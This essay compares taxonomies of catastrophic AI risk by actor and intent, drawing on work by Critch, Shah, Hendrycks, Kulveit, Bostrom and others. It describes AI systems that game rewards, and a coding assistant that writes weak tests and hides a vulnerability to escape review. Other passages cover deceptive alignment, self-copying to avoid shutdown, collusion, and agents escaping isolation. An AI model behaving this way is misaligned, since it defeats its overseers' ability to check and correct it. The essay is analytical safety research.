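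The war in the AI scenario makes it difficult to classify. Critch and Tsimerman describe this category as omnicide without any human intention "to commit omnicide". But people on both sides of the war kill deliberately, and a large portion of humanity dies in it. In the other intentional categories, an intent to kill some people is enough. If that is also enough here, the case fits a human category, probably states, and the first-match rule moves it there before anyone considers the AI systems. If only an intent to kill nearly everyone counts, the AI scenario keeps its label, but the state scenario no longer qualifies for its own because no leader had that intent.

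The table shows which category each story would fall into under three readings of the rules. In the first two, any intent to kill counts if it contributed to the omnicide. The first keeps the published order, and the second reverses it to AI, individuals, institutions, then states.

| Published label | Any contributing intent, states first | Any contributing intent, AI first | Only an intent to kill nearly everyone |
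|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | AI (the machines kill protesters) | AI | Unintentional |
| States | States | States | Unintentional |
| Institutions | States (governments attack the companies) | Institutions | Institutions |
| Individuals | States, if governments fight in the conflicts that follow the attack | AI, if the systems trained for the attack share its aim | Individuals |
| AI | States (if governments fight in the war) | AI | AI |

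Reversing the order changes the result for three of the five stories. When states are checked first, the AI category includes only the cases left over, which excludes any catastrophe in which a government also killed people. A count made this way would find few omnicides by AI, however dangerous the systems were. When AI is checked first, a killing by terrorists who trained a system to kill for them could be attributed to the system rather than to them. Critch and Tsimerman offer the first-match rule only to make the categories mutually exclusive, which it does, but it does not establish who was most to blame.

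A fourth reading does reproduce all five published labels. On this reading, the label depends on who, if anyone, intended to kill through the act that directly killed most people. The answer is nobody for the solar panels, the company for the pathogens, the small groups for the rehearsed attack, and the AI systems for the harvest. For the drone war it is states, provided that setting a red line counts as intent. Critch and Tsimerman may have had this reading in mind, but they don't state it, and their phrase "originating intent to kill" suggests the start of the chain of events rather than its end.

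Even on this reading, the first story differs only slightly from the last. The AI systems that harvest people do so for carbon, with no evident aim of killing anyone. Their act still counts as purposeful in the strict sense because they use the people themselves as a means, whereas the robots that replace the farms use only the land. This difference matters morally to anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect.

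The AI scenario also contains many human failures that the taxonomy doesn't record. Companies use AGI systems in public while passing them off as narrower ones. A robotics company supplies the social media AI with discounted robots for a publicity stunt, and an employee takes a bribe. None of these people intends to kill, so their failures don't affect the classification. *TASRA*, by contrast, would classify the scenario by what the creators expected. The two trees are best used together, since one identifies who meant to kill and the other shows what the creators should answer for.

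### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues wanted to group paths to harm that need similar defences, a more practical aim than Critch and Tsimerman's. The table gives Shah and colleagues' definition of each area and the main driver shown in their diagram.

| Area | Definition | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the AI system to take harmful actions, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
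| Misalignment | The AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer" | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI system "produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm", but did not know they would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Harms from the interactions of multiple people, organisations or AI systems, which changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented | Incentives, culture and so on |

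Misalignment and mistakes both involve a system that does harm its developer didn't want. They differ in whether the system knew it would cause that harm. The other conditions in the definition of a mistake distinguish it from structural risks and misuse. The sequence of outputs has to be short, so that the social setting stays roughly constant while the system produces them. Over a longer sequence, the harm may be structural. The user also must not have asked for the harm or intended it, because the case would then be misuse.

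It is not obvious what it means for an AI system to know something, so Shah and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reasons for a harmful output. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. For example, a system might make a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't mentioned it. The joke would be a mistake. It would be misalignment if the system had the information about the funeral and made the joke anyway for a reason its designers would not endorse.

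Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very broad notion of knowledge. It covers both a bias that works like an instinct and a system that training has led to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. One of their examples of misalignment is a loan-approval system that rejects minority applicants because part of the model changes its evaluation according to their protected status. Another is sycophancy. In a study they cite, a model's opinion of an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. They also imagine a stock-trading system that was rewarded in training for profitable fraud and penalised only when caught, so that it came to regard its trades as legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud.

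The Model Penal Code's test for knowledge is much stricter than this definition, which doesn't require the loan system to be certain of anything. The system's closest human equivalent is probably a bank clerk with an unconscious prejudice. Most people wouldn't say that the clerk knowingly harms applicants, and they would be even less likely to call the loan system an adversary. The definition therefore requires much less than the word "knowingly" suggests. This makes it easier to apply to present systems, but the label "misalignment" alone doesn't show whether a system was working against anyone.

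### One piece of harmful code in four areas

Suppose a coding assistant writes software that shuts down a regional electricity grid. The harm could fall in any of the four areas, depending on how the code came to be written.

In the simplest version, a user who wants to cause a blackout asks an AI assistant for a program that will do so, and the assistant writes it even though its developer has forbidden this. The case is misuse, but if the assistant could recognise what the program was for, the case also fits the definition of misalignment, because the assistant knowingly caused harm that the developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues allow such overlaps. A developer would have reason both to block the user and to find out why the assistant complied.

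In another version, nobody asks for anything harmful. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant whose developers reward it according to how many of its proposed changes go into use. It learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. It writes weak tests that its code will pass, and takes shortcuts where reviewers probably won't notice. After its developers give it more permissions and less oversight, it slips in a vulnerability that lets it put code into use without review. If this vulnerability brings down the grid, the case counts as misalignment.

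The assistant might instead write a sound program from the specification it received. The utility has an old controller that interprets one command in an undocumented, non-standard way. The program sends that command and the grid shuts down. This is a mistake, because the assistant had no way to know how the controller behaved.

Many software companies might cut back on reviewing AI-written code because their competitors have done so and are releasing products faster. Utilities buy the products for the same reason. Small incompatibilities build up over several years until the grid's systems fail together. This harm is structural, because a single company that kept its reviewers would have lost customers and the grid would still have failed.

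An investigator could find it hard to tell misalignment from a mistake. Suppose the program contains a common security flaw that the assistant learned from thousands of badly written examples. Shah and colleagues' definition makes this misalignment, because faulty training data count as an intrinsic reason. It does so even if the assistant had nothing to gain from the flaw, and although an engineer would call it a bug. To show that the flaw was a mistake, the investigator would need to show that the model and its training contained no information from which the harm could have been predicted. Failing to find such information with a probe wouldn't prove this, since a better probe might find it.

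A further case falls outside all four areas. A company builds a coding assistant specifically to attack power grids, and it works as planned. The user and the system both do what the developer intends, so the harm is neither misuse nor misalignment, and nobody has made a mistake. It isn't structural either, because the company could have prevented it by not building the assistant. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are not exhaustive, and the omission makes sense in a paper about what a well-meaning developer can do. Critch and Tsimerman would assign a deadlier version of this case to institutions.

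### Rogue AIs and accidents in two other schemes

An earlier division also gives AI systems their own category. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of catastrophe and matches each to a type of cause. Malicious use is intentional, an AI race is environmental or structural, organisational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs are internal. The paper cites Yampolskiy for the causes, which correspond to his "on purpose", "environment", "by mistake" and "independently". Yampolskiy's examples of environmental causes were a cosmic ray and a signal from space, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues mean pressure from competitors.

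They define rogue AIs as systems that pursue goals against our interests, and describe several ways such systems might arise or escape control. One is proxy gaming, which others call reward hacking. In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI that was supposed to finish the course scored more by circling and hitting the same three targets, though it kept crashing and set its boat on fire. Another is goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it adapts. An AI that often finds money or power useful might come to seek it for its own sake, as some people do. A system with almost any goal may also have reason to seek power and avoid being shut down. Finally, a system may learn to deceive. Researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its success through a camera. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to have grasped the ball.

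*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had treated very similar behaviour as accidental, such as a cleaning robot switching off its own vision. Hendrycks and colleagues put such behaviour in a separate category because of what it might lead to in a more capable system. They admitted that this part of their paper was more speculative than the rest, and the boat and the robot arm are weak evidence for a takeover. The examples do show that a system can satisfy a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose, without anyone having planned it.

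The four sources of risk that Hendrycks and colleagues describe also overlap. Their discussions of malicious use and rogue AIs both include the possibility that a person might release a power-seeking AI on purpose. They also describe chains of causes, such as a race that might lead a company to spend less on security, so that one of its systems leaks to someone with bad intentions. They call their categories "proximate causes", which would mean classifying this example by its last step, as malicious use. But they give no rule for choosing among the sources, and they may not have needed one in an overview for a wide audience.

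*The AI Risk Spectrum* identifies three main causes of AI risk and separates them by who or what bears primary responsibility. In misuse, people use AI as a tool to do harm. In misalignment, the AI system itself produces the harmful behaviour. In systemic risks, harm emerges from complex interactions and responsibility is spread among many actors. The paper treats accidents as a "risk amplifier" rather than a cause, along with competitive races, corporate indifference, coordination failures and unpredictability. These amplifiers make the three main risks more likely or more severe.

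This leaves some harms without a category. The grid agent caused a blackout when it burned out a worn transmission line, but it didn't amplify misuse, misalignment or a systemic risk. Harms from indifference also lack a category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of Ford, which discovered that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a collision, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept making the car. It seems strange to say that Ford only amplified a risk. Critch and Russell's "wilful indifference" describes the company's part better.

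"Responsibility" is also an awkward word to apply to an AI system, and critics of the term "rogue" would object to it. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, an undated web version of the same textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, divides risks by "who is responsible for the risk". But it attributes misalignment to problems in the machine-learning process and other technical difficulties in design, which doesn't identify who is responsible. The category makes more sense if responsibility means only that the behaviour originated in the system. A company could then still be fully responsible, in the ordinary sense, for a misaligned product.

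The schemes classify one real incident differently. While training GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and discovered the error only after training had finished. *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents this as an accident, and it cites Shah and colleagues for its account of accidents. But Shah and colleagues list an incorrect reward function among the intrinsic reasons for harmful outputs, so the model was misaligned by their definition. Both classifications are defensible, because the researchers caused the error by accident and the resulting model reliably pursued the wrong objective.

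The next table compares the three schemes on this incident and three of the coding cases.

| Case | Shah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user obtains code for an attack | Misuse, possibly with misalignment | Malicious use | Misuse |
| An assistant hides a vulnerability to escape review | Misalignment | Rogue AI | Misalignment |
| A programmer reverses the sign of the reward | Misalignment | Organisational risk | Accident (an amplifier) |
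| Competing companies all cut back on review | Structural risk | AI race | Systemic risk, amplified by a race |

The schemes give the same classification when someone or something behaves like an adversary, and roughly the same one for competition. They differ on the reversed-sign case, in which a person's mistake produced a system with a bad objective, because it is unclear whether to classify the mistake or the system.

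### Harm that adapts to safeguards

The main advantage of treating an AI system as an actor is that it identifies harms that may resist attempts to stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that oil spills and nuclear contamination are hard to clean up but do not actively resist containment. A power-seeking AI might copy itself in case people turned some copies off.

The distinction also affects what counts as an improvement. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so Shah and colleagues recommend making systems more capable as one way to reduce them. With misalignment, greater capability can add to the danger, because a system that plans well is better at hiding a bad goal. Shah and colleagues also warn developers about using a monitor's alarms as a training signal, since the system might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

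If a risk's category is uncertain, it may be safer to assume misalignment. Shah and colleagues argue that defences strong enough to stop an adversary should generally stop mistakes as well. Defences designed only for mistakes won't necessarily stop an adversary. But the stronger defences are expensive, and using them on every loan-approval program would be wasteful.

The view requires more assumptions in some schemes than in others. Critch and Tsimerman's last category requires an AI system to have its own "capacity for self-directed agency" and an intent to kill. In their story, the social media AI acquires its wish to survive by imitating people, so they assume that imitation can produce a real drive and not just talk of one. Hendrycks and colleagues need three premises, which they call plausible but not certain: people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, perfectly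 controlled agents will probably be harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and some imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans. The amount companies now spend on agents supports the first premise. The argument depends most on the third, which is the one sceptics reject.

Shah and colleagues make the fewest assumptions in general, but they assume more about the case that worries them most. In this case, which they call deceptive alignment, a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want, and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. The word "adversary" fits this case best, but they also had the least evidence for it. Of the three ingredients they identify, they thought systems were very likely to learn to plan, and they considered flawed specifications very common. They were much less sure that training would produce unwanted long-term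 goals, which they rated anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and they had not seen an example when they wrote in 2025.

None of the schemes' categories exactly match the cases where safeguards begin to fail. The biased loan system is misaligned by Shah and colleagues' definition, but it will keep making the same error until someone corrects it. Bacteria, by contrast, adapt to antibiotics without knowing anything. If adaptation matters most for safety, it might be better to define the category by adaptation. An engineer could test for it by blocking the route by which a system causes harm and seeing whether the system finds another. OpenAI's agents, which in July 2026 got past the controls meant to isolate them, would probably qualify, whether or not they intended anything.

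## The view that many harms have no single actor

Some writers think that the largest harms from AI may include some that no single actor causes. Blaming a harm on a company or a misaligned system assumes that it has a particular source. Instead, many people and systems could each do something ordinary, partly because the others are doing it, and together cause a disaster that nobody intended. Anyone classifying such a disaster by actor and intent would have to choose one participant somewhat arbitrarily or conclude that it had no actor.

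### Causes further back than the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk to misuse and accidents because they thought those two categories focus attention on the last step before a harm. At that step, a person misused the technology or a system malfunctioned, so the obvious remedies are rules for users, better engineering and punishment. They compare this to explaining an avalanche by whatever set it off, when it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, argues that looking at the slope is more practical because many people could set off the avalanche, and a plan that relies on stopping them has to stop every one.

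Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as a historical example. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to cause the war because interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates how a technology can contribute to harm even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

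AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war that followed might not involve any AI systems.

Incentives can also affect how people build AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors', and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

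The nuclear case supports the structural view better than the Uber case does, because it may have no culprit. At Uber, particular engineers made a decision, and reversing it would probably have prevented the death. The pressure on them explains why they made it and why other engineers in their position might have done the same.

Dafoe later stated the idea more broadly, using the combustion engine as an example. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, which are hard to blame on the malice or negligence of any one person or group.

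Competition can encourage safety, since many people will pay more for a safe car. It creates the most pressure to cut corners when the harm falls mainly on people who neither buy nor sell the product. An AI catastrophe would harm many such people.

### Diffusion of responsibility

The first type of risk in *TASRA* is diffusion of responsibility. It includes the 2010 flash crash, which no single company's intentions would explain. People were able to reverse the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not be possible with more powerful systems.

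They also tell a story about hiring. Scientists release an algorithm that answers questions about people from public data, and employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed because unemployment predicts property crime. News of the arrests then becomes further evidence that such people are likely to be arrested. The employers want reliable staff and the police want to solve crimes, but together they trap a group of people in poverty.

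The "production web" story describes the same problem across the whole economy. Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and managers soon let it run their departments. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Firms that keep human workers can't match their competitors' prices, so nearly all of them automate or fail. Life improves in most countries at first, and many people who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire.

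The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they negotiate faster than people do. Firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing eventually supply everything the others need, so the group can operate without anyone outside it and no longer has a commercial reason to look after people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out, but by then people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't easily shut them down.

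Nobody in the story gives a company the goal of harming people. The software learns its objectives by imitating human business leaders, who want some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. These objectives are fairly harmless while companies need human workers and customers, but they become dangerous once that need disappears. A single company could not prevent this by keeping humans in charge, because it would go out of business.

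The story requires regulators to fail for a long time. Critch and Russell compare the problem to lead in food, which can damage people's minds even though no single meal contains enough to notice. Regulation largely solved that problem, and they think some institution will similarly have to watch how automated companies interact, since auditing each company separately could miss the danger.

### Gradual disempowerment

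*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from the economy to culture and the state. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to take power. David Krueger, who also criticised the division into accidents and misuse, is a co-author.

On this view, large social systems serve human interests fairly well for two reasons: people steer them openly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work. In the US, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, so companies need people as both customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and respond to them. If AI systems did most of this work,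 governments and companies would have much less reason to care what people wanted.

Some countries already show part of this effect. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the money to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes on AI profits to have similar incentives. It would also have less to fear from a revolt if AI systems replaced its police and soldiers, because people can refuse orders that machines would carry out.

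One remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and share the money. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. It protects people from a harmful economy only as long as the state acts in their interests. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, so people might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it.

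At first, people might be richer than today but have less and less say in how society develops. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues state that none of this requires a deliberate scheme, and that it could happen while every AI system follows its instructions. In their scenario, a company that lobbies against regulation intends to protect its profits, and a ministry that replaces its staff intends to save money. Nobody intends the combined result, though some of them may foresee it. A minister who had read *Gradual Disempowerment* and automated the civil service anyway would be causing a foreseen side effect, or at least taking a known risk. The argument relies largely on historical analogy, so it explains how people could lose power better than it shows how likely this is.

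### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until an event triggers its collapse.

She illustrates the second with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to make more dangerous pathogens. Governments watch everyone, which discourages dissent, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow.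 Governments can't coordinate a response because people no longer trust them or one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh describes the cyberattack as orchestrated, so under a scheme that classifies harms by their last cause, the catastrophe would count as misuse. But a healthier society might have suffered badly for a week after a similar attack and then recovered. The attackers' intent explains the power cuts but not why civilisation collapsed. People could have tried to prevent the collapse long before the attack, for example by making markets more stable.

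One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's story for including only feedback that makes matters worse and showing society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, and to react to what they believe AI will do before it happens. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

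The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but both assume that opposition eventually loses. If Jedlička is right, a catastrophe could change category as it unfolds. A slow loss of influence that nobody intended might provoke a violent conflict in which people intend to kill. Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide has the same complication, because it includes machines deliberately killing protesters.

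### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Interactions among AI systems can also cause harm on a smaller scale, where researchers can test them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though another outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways people don't want, such as when sellers keep prices high together.

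Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two language models that chose how cars should make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one on American conventions, under which drivers move to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, under which drivers move to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), whereas models without this training failed in 2 (5%). Each model followed its own country's rule, so the failures can't be traced to bad intent. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now old, and the researchers expect this kind of failure to become rarer as systems get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which greater ability could make worse.

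As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark in which groups of AI agents share a lake for fishing, a pasture for grazing or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. When one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more themselves. Aligning every agent with its own user wouldn't necessarily help, because the users may want different things. They give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This suits the user, but if everyone's assistant did it, nobody could find a table.

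Some of the evidence on collusion comes from real markets. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing sellers. Algorithms can learn that keeping prices high is profitable even if their developers never intended them to collude. Hammond and colleagues add that it may be hard to say that a simple pricing algorithm intends anything.

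These cases also show that one participant can sometimes easily prevent a harm that comes from an interaction. If either driving model had adopted the other's convention, the road would have been clear. If one of two petrol stations cut its prices, the other would have trouble keeping its own high. Only the lake clearly fits the idea that changing one actor makes little difference, because the other agents can catch whatever a restrained agent leaves. None of the three harms requires anyone to intend it.

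### Ten developers and one reform

The usual test for a structural harm is whether a change in one actor's behaviour would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues apply this test strictly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply it more loosely, looking for situations in which such a change leaves the level of risk basically the same.

Suppose ten developers each cut a safeguard, and each cut adds an independent 10% chance of disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of disaster is about 65%. If one developer restores its safeguard, the chance of disaster falls only to about 61%.

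The harm looks structural on the looser test, since one reform leaves most of the risk in place. But four percentage points can matter a great deal. If the disaster would kill a million people, the reform would save nearly 39,000 lives on average. The effect of one reform also shrinks gradually as the number of developers grows:

| Developers without the safeguard | Chance of disaster | Chance after one restores it | Share of the risk removed |
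|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 47% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 16% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% | 6% |
| 20 | 88% | 86% | 2% |

Nothing in the table marks the point at which the risk becomes structural. The number of developers doesn't determine this either. If one of the ten had a 50% chance of causing a disaster and the others had a 1% chance each, the total would be about 54%. Reforming the worst developer would reduce it to about 9%, so most people would say that developer was the problem.

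The strict test can give different answers before and after a disaster. Beforehand, no developer can do much about the total risk. But in about six in ten disasters in the original example, exactly one of the ten cuts was the cause, and the developer that made it could have prevented the disaster by keeping its safeguard. The same situation can therefore be a structural risk in advance, even though most of the disasters it leads to could each have been prevented by a single actor.

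The calculation also leaves out incentives. It gives the same result for ten careless developers unaware of one another as for ten who cut their safeguards to keep up with the competition. But competition affects what happens after one of them reforms. The total risk might not fall if its customers move to a careless rival and increase the risk there, or it could fall to zero if its example persuades the others. The first developer to reform removes only four percentage points of risk, while the last removes ten. A developer might therefore reasonably refuse to reform alone for the smaller reduction and still support a rule that binds all ten.

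### Whether "structural" excuses decision-makers

Critics can object that harms are called "structural" when nobody has found a culprit, and that the label lets identifiable people blame their incentives. *TASRA* is open to this objection. If ten companies each knew of a danger and carried on separately, its decision tree would put their case in Type 1 before reaching the question of what they knew. If only one company had done this, the case would come under wilful indifference.

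The Uber crash prompted a similar complaint. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* described it as an accident with structural causes, and a commenter replied that the engineers had surely realised turning off the brake would make the car less safe. In the commenter's view, the engineers chose looking good over safety, perhaps telling themselves they had no choice.

The post's main answer is that structure is a perspective on a risk, which can overlap with misuse and accidents. The question of who decided what therefore still applies, and a structural explanation usually identifies more people who could have acted differently, such as a chief executive whose plans put engineers under pressure, or a legislature that gave regulators too few staff. In the example of the ten developers, each is also answerable for creating a 10% chance of disaster, whatever the other nine did.

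This answer works, but it means giving up on structural risk as a separate category with clear boundaries. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts that if structure is only a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Its author later considered sorting cases by whether they were mostly due to malice, incompetence or incentives, but conceded that the meaning of "mostly" was unclear.

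It therefore seems better to ask about both the actor and the structure. Once investigators know who made a harmful decision, they can ask whether a replacement under the same pressures would probably have made it too. If so, dismissing the person may be fair but won't do much to prevent the next disaster.

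## Whether states, groups or individuals pose the greater danger

Schemes for classifying AI risks usually divide actors who intend harm by size, as Critch and Tsimerman do when they separate states, institutions and individuals, because actors of different sizes differ in number, resources and how easily they can be deterred or detected. A state can spend billions of dollars and employ thousands of specialists, but there are only about two hundred states. There are more than eight billion individuals, most of whom have few resources and no wish to hurt anyone. States have territory and leaders that an enemy can threaten, so deterrence may restrain them, but it has little effect on someone who expects to die in the attack. A large weapons programme also needs buildings, staff and supplies that foreign intelligence agencies can look for, while a person working alone may leave few traces.

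Strong actors are more likely to succeed if they try, while weak ones are more numerous and harder to deter or watch. Which matters more depends on how difficult the attack is, and AI could make attacks easier. Most of the research is about biological weapons, but much of the reasoning applies to any attack that takes several steps.

### Who would want to destroy the world

Torres (2016), a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, complained that scholars had said little about the kinds of people who might use dangerous technologies, on purpose or by accident. Torres compares two worlds. In world A, almost everyone has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In world B, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. World A might be the better place to live if its people were all peaceful and those of world B were not,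 even though world B looks safer judged by technology alone.

The comparison shows that motive matters, but it depends on everyone in world A being peaceful. With weapons like these in every home, one violent person would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Few people or groups seem to have such a motive. *Going Viral*, an article on bioterrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, lists apocalyptic cults and some radical environmentalists, far-right groups and Islamist extremists as those who might take an interest in biological weapons after COVID-19. It predicts that the pandemic will discourage most other terrorist groups. A likely reason is that most of them want things a global plague would not give them, such as territory or a change of government.

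The actors with the most power over global risks mostly do not want a catastrophe. *Who shapes global risk*, a forum post, observes that ordinary people have no influence on whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war, because very few groups hold that power. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts by asking who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. The answer could be a government that built a nuclear arsenal for deterrence and then started a war by mistake. Torres recommends combining this approach with one that looks for people who want to destroy the world. This seems right, since the second approach alone would miss that government.

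### Lone destroyers and first strikes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether some future technology could devastate civilisation by default. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. "By default" means under what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, in which states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. Some of these actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

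Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably use it to devastate civilisation. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if each attack does more damage. He calls this type "easy nukes", after an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a hundred million belonged to the residual, it would have about eighty members. In reality, the material for a bomb is very hard to produce. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no non-state actor has ever had one.

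A Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", involves powerful actors instead. These actors can produce "civilization-devastating harms", according to the definition quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum page on the paper. They also have an incentive to do so, for example because a new weapon gives a large advantage to whoever attacks first. They can have this incentive without wanting civilisation to end. A government that would prefer peace might attack because it expects its rival to. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* raises a similar worry about biological weapons. It finds no evidence that any state programme has directly tried to develop one that could threaten humanity's existence, but warns that the logic of deterrence could give states a reason to.

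The two types call for different remedies, because a treaty would not restrain a lone attacker and watching every citizen would not stop a government from striking first. Bostrom thinks a general defence against easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance everywhere, though licences and background checks could give partial protection. To guard against first strikes, he recommends using times of relative peace to build better ways of settling international disputes.

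Ćirković, an astronomer who has replied to Bostrom, would rather shrink the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. This would restrict freedom much less than universal surveillance, and it could help while attacks remain difficult. But it would be a poor defence against easy nukes, because cutting the number of would-be destroyers from eighty to eight would still leave eight people able to attack.

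### RAND's attacker levels

Bostrom's two types concern the ends of the range, but AI companies also have to consider the attackers in between. In a report on protecting model weights from theft, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", from amateur attempts to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. An operation at the top level might involve about a thousand experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and the state's infrastructure and legal protection.

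RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, so there is no sharp break between a strong criminal group and a weak state. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and estimated how feasible each method of stealing the weights would be at each level. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 such methods. A company can use the estimates to decide which attackers it needs to keep out and what that would take.

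The levels classify operations by their resources, so the same state can appear at more than one level, depending on how much it cares about the target. This suits a security team, which can plan for a given strength of attack without knowing who is behind it or why. Judging who poses the greater danger also requires knowing how many attackers there are at each level and how often they try.

### The risk-chain model

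Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, bring numbers and ability together in a simple model of biological attacks. An actor starts with an intention and has to get through N steps, all of which must succeed. The model makes three main assumptions:

- The steps are independent, so the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step.
- An actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors nearly always fail, very strong ones nearly always succeed, and a little extra power helps most in the middle.
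- Actors' power follows a power law, under which a tenfold increase in power always reduces the number of actors by the same factor. There are therefore many weak actors and very few strong ones.

On these assumptions, *Who Should We Fear More* concludes that if an attack happened, it would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

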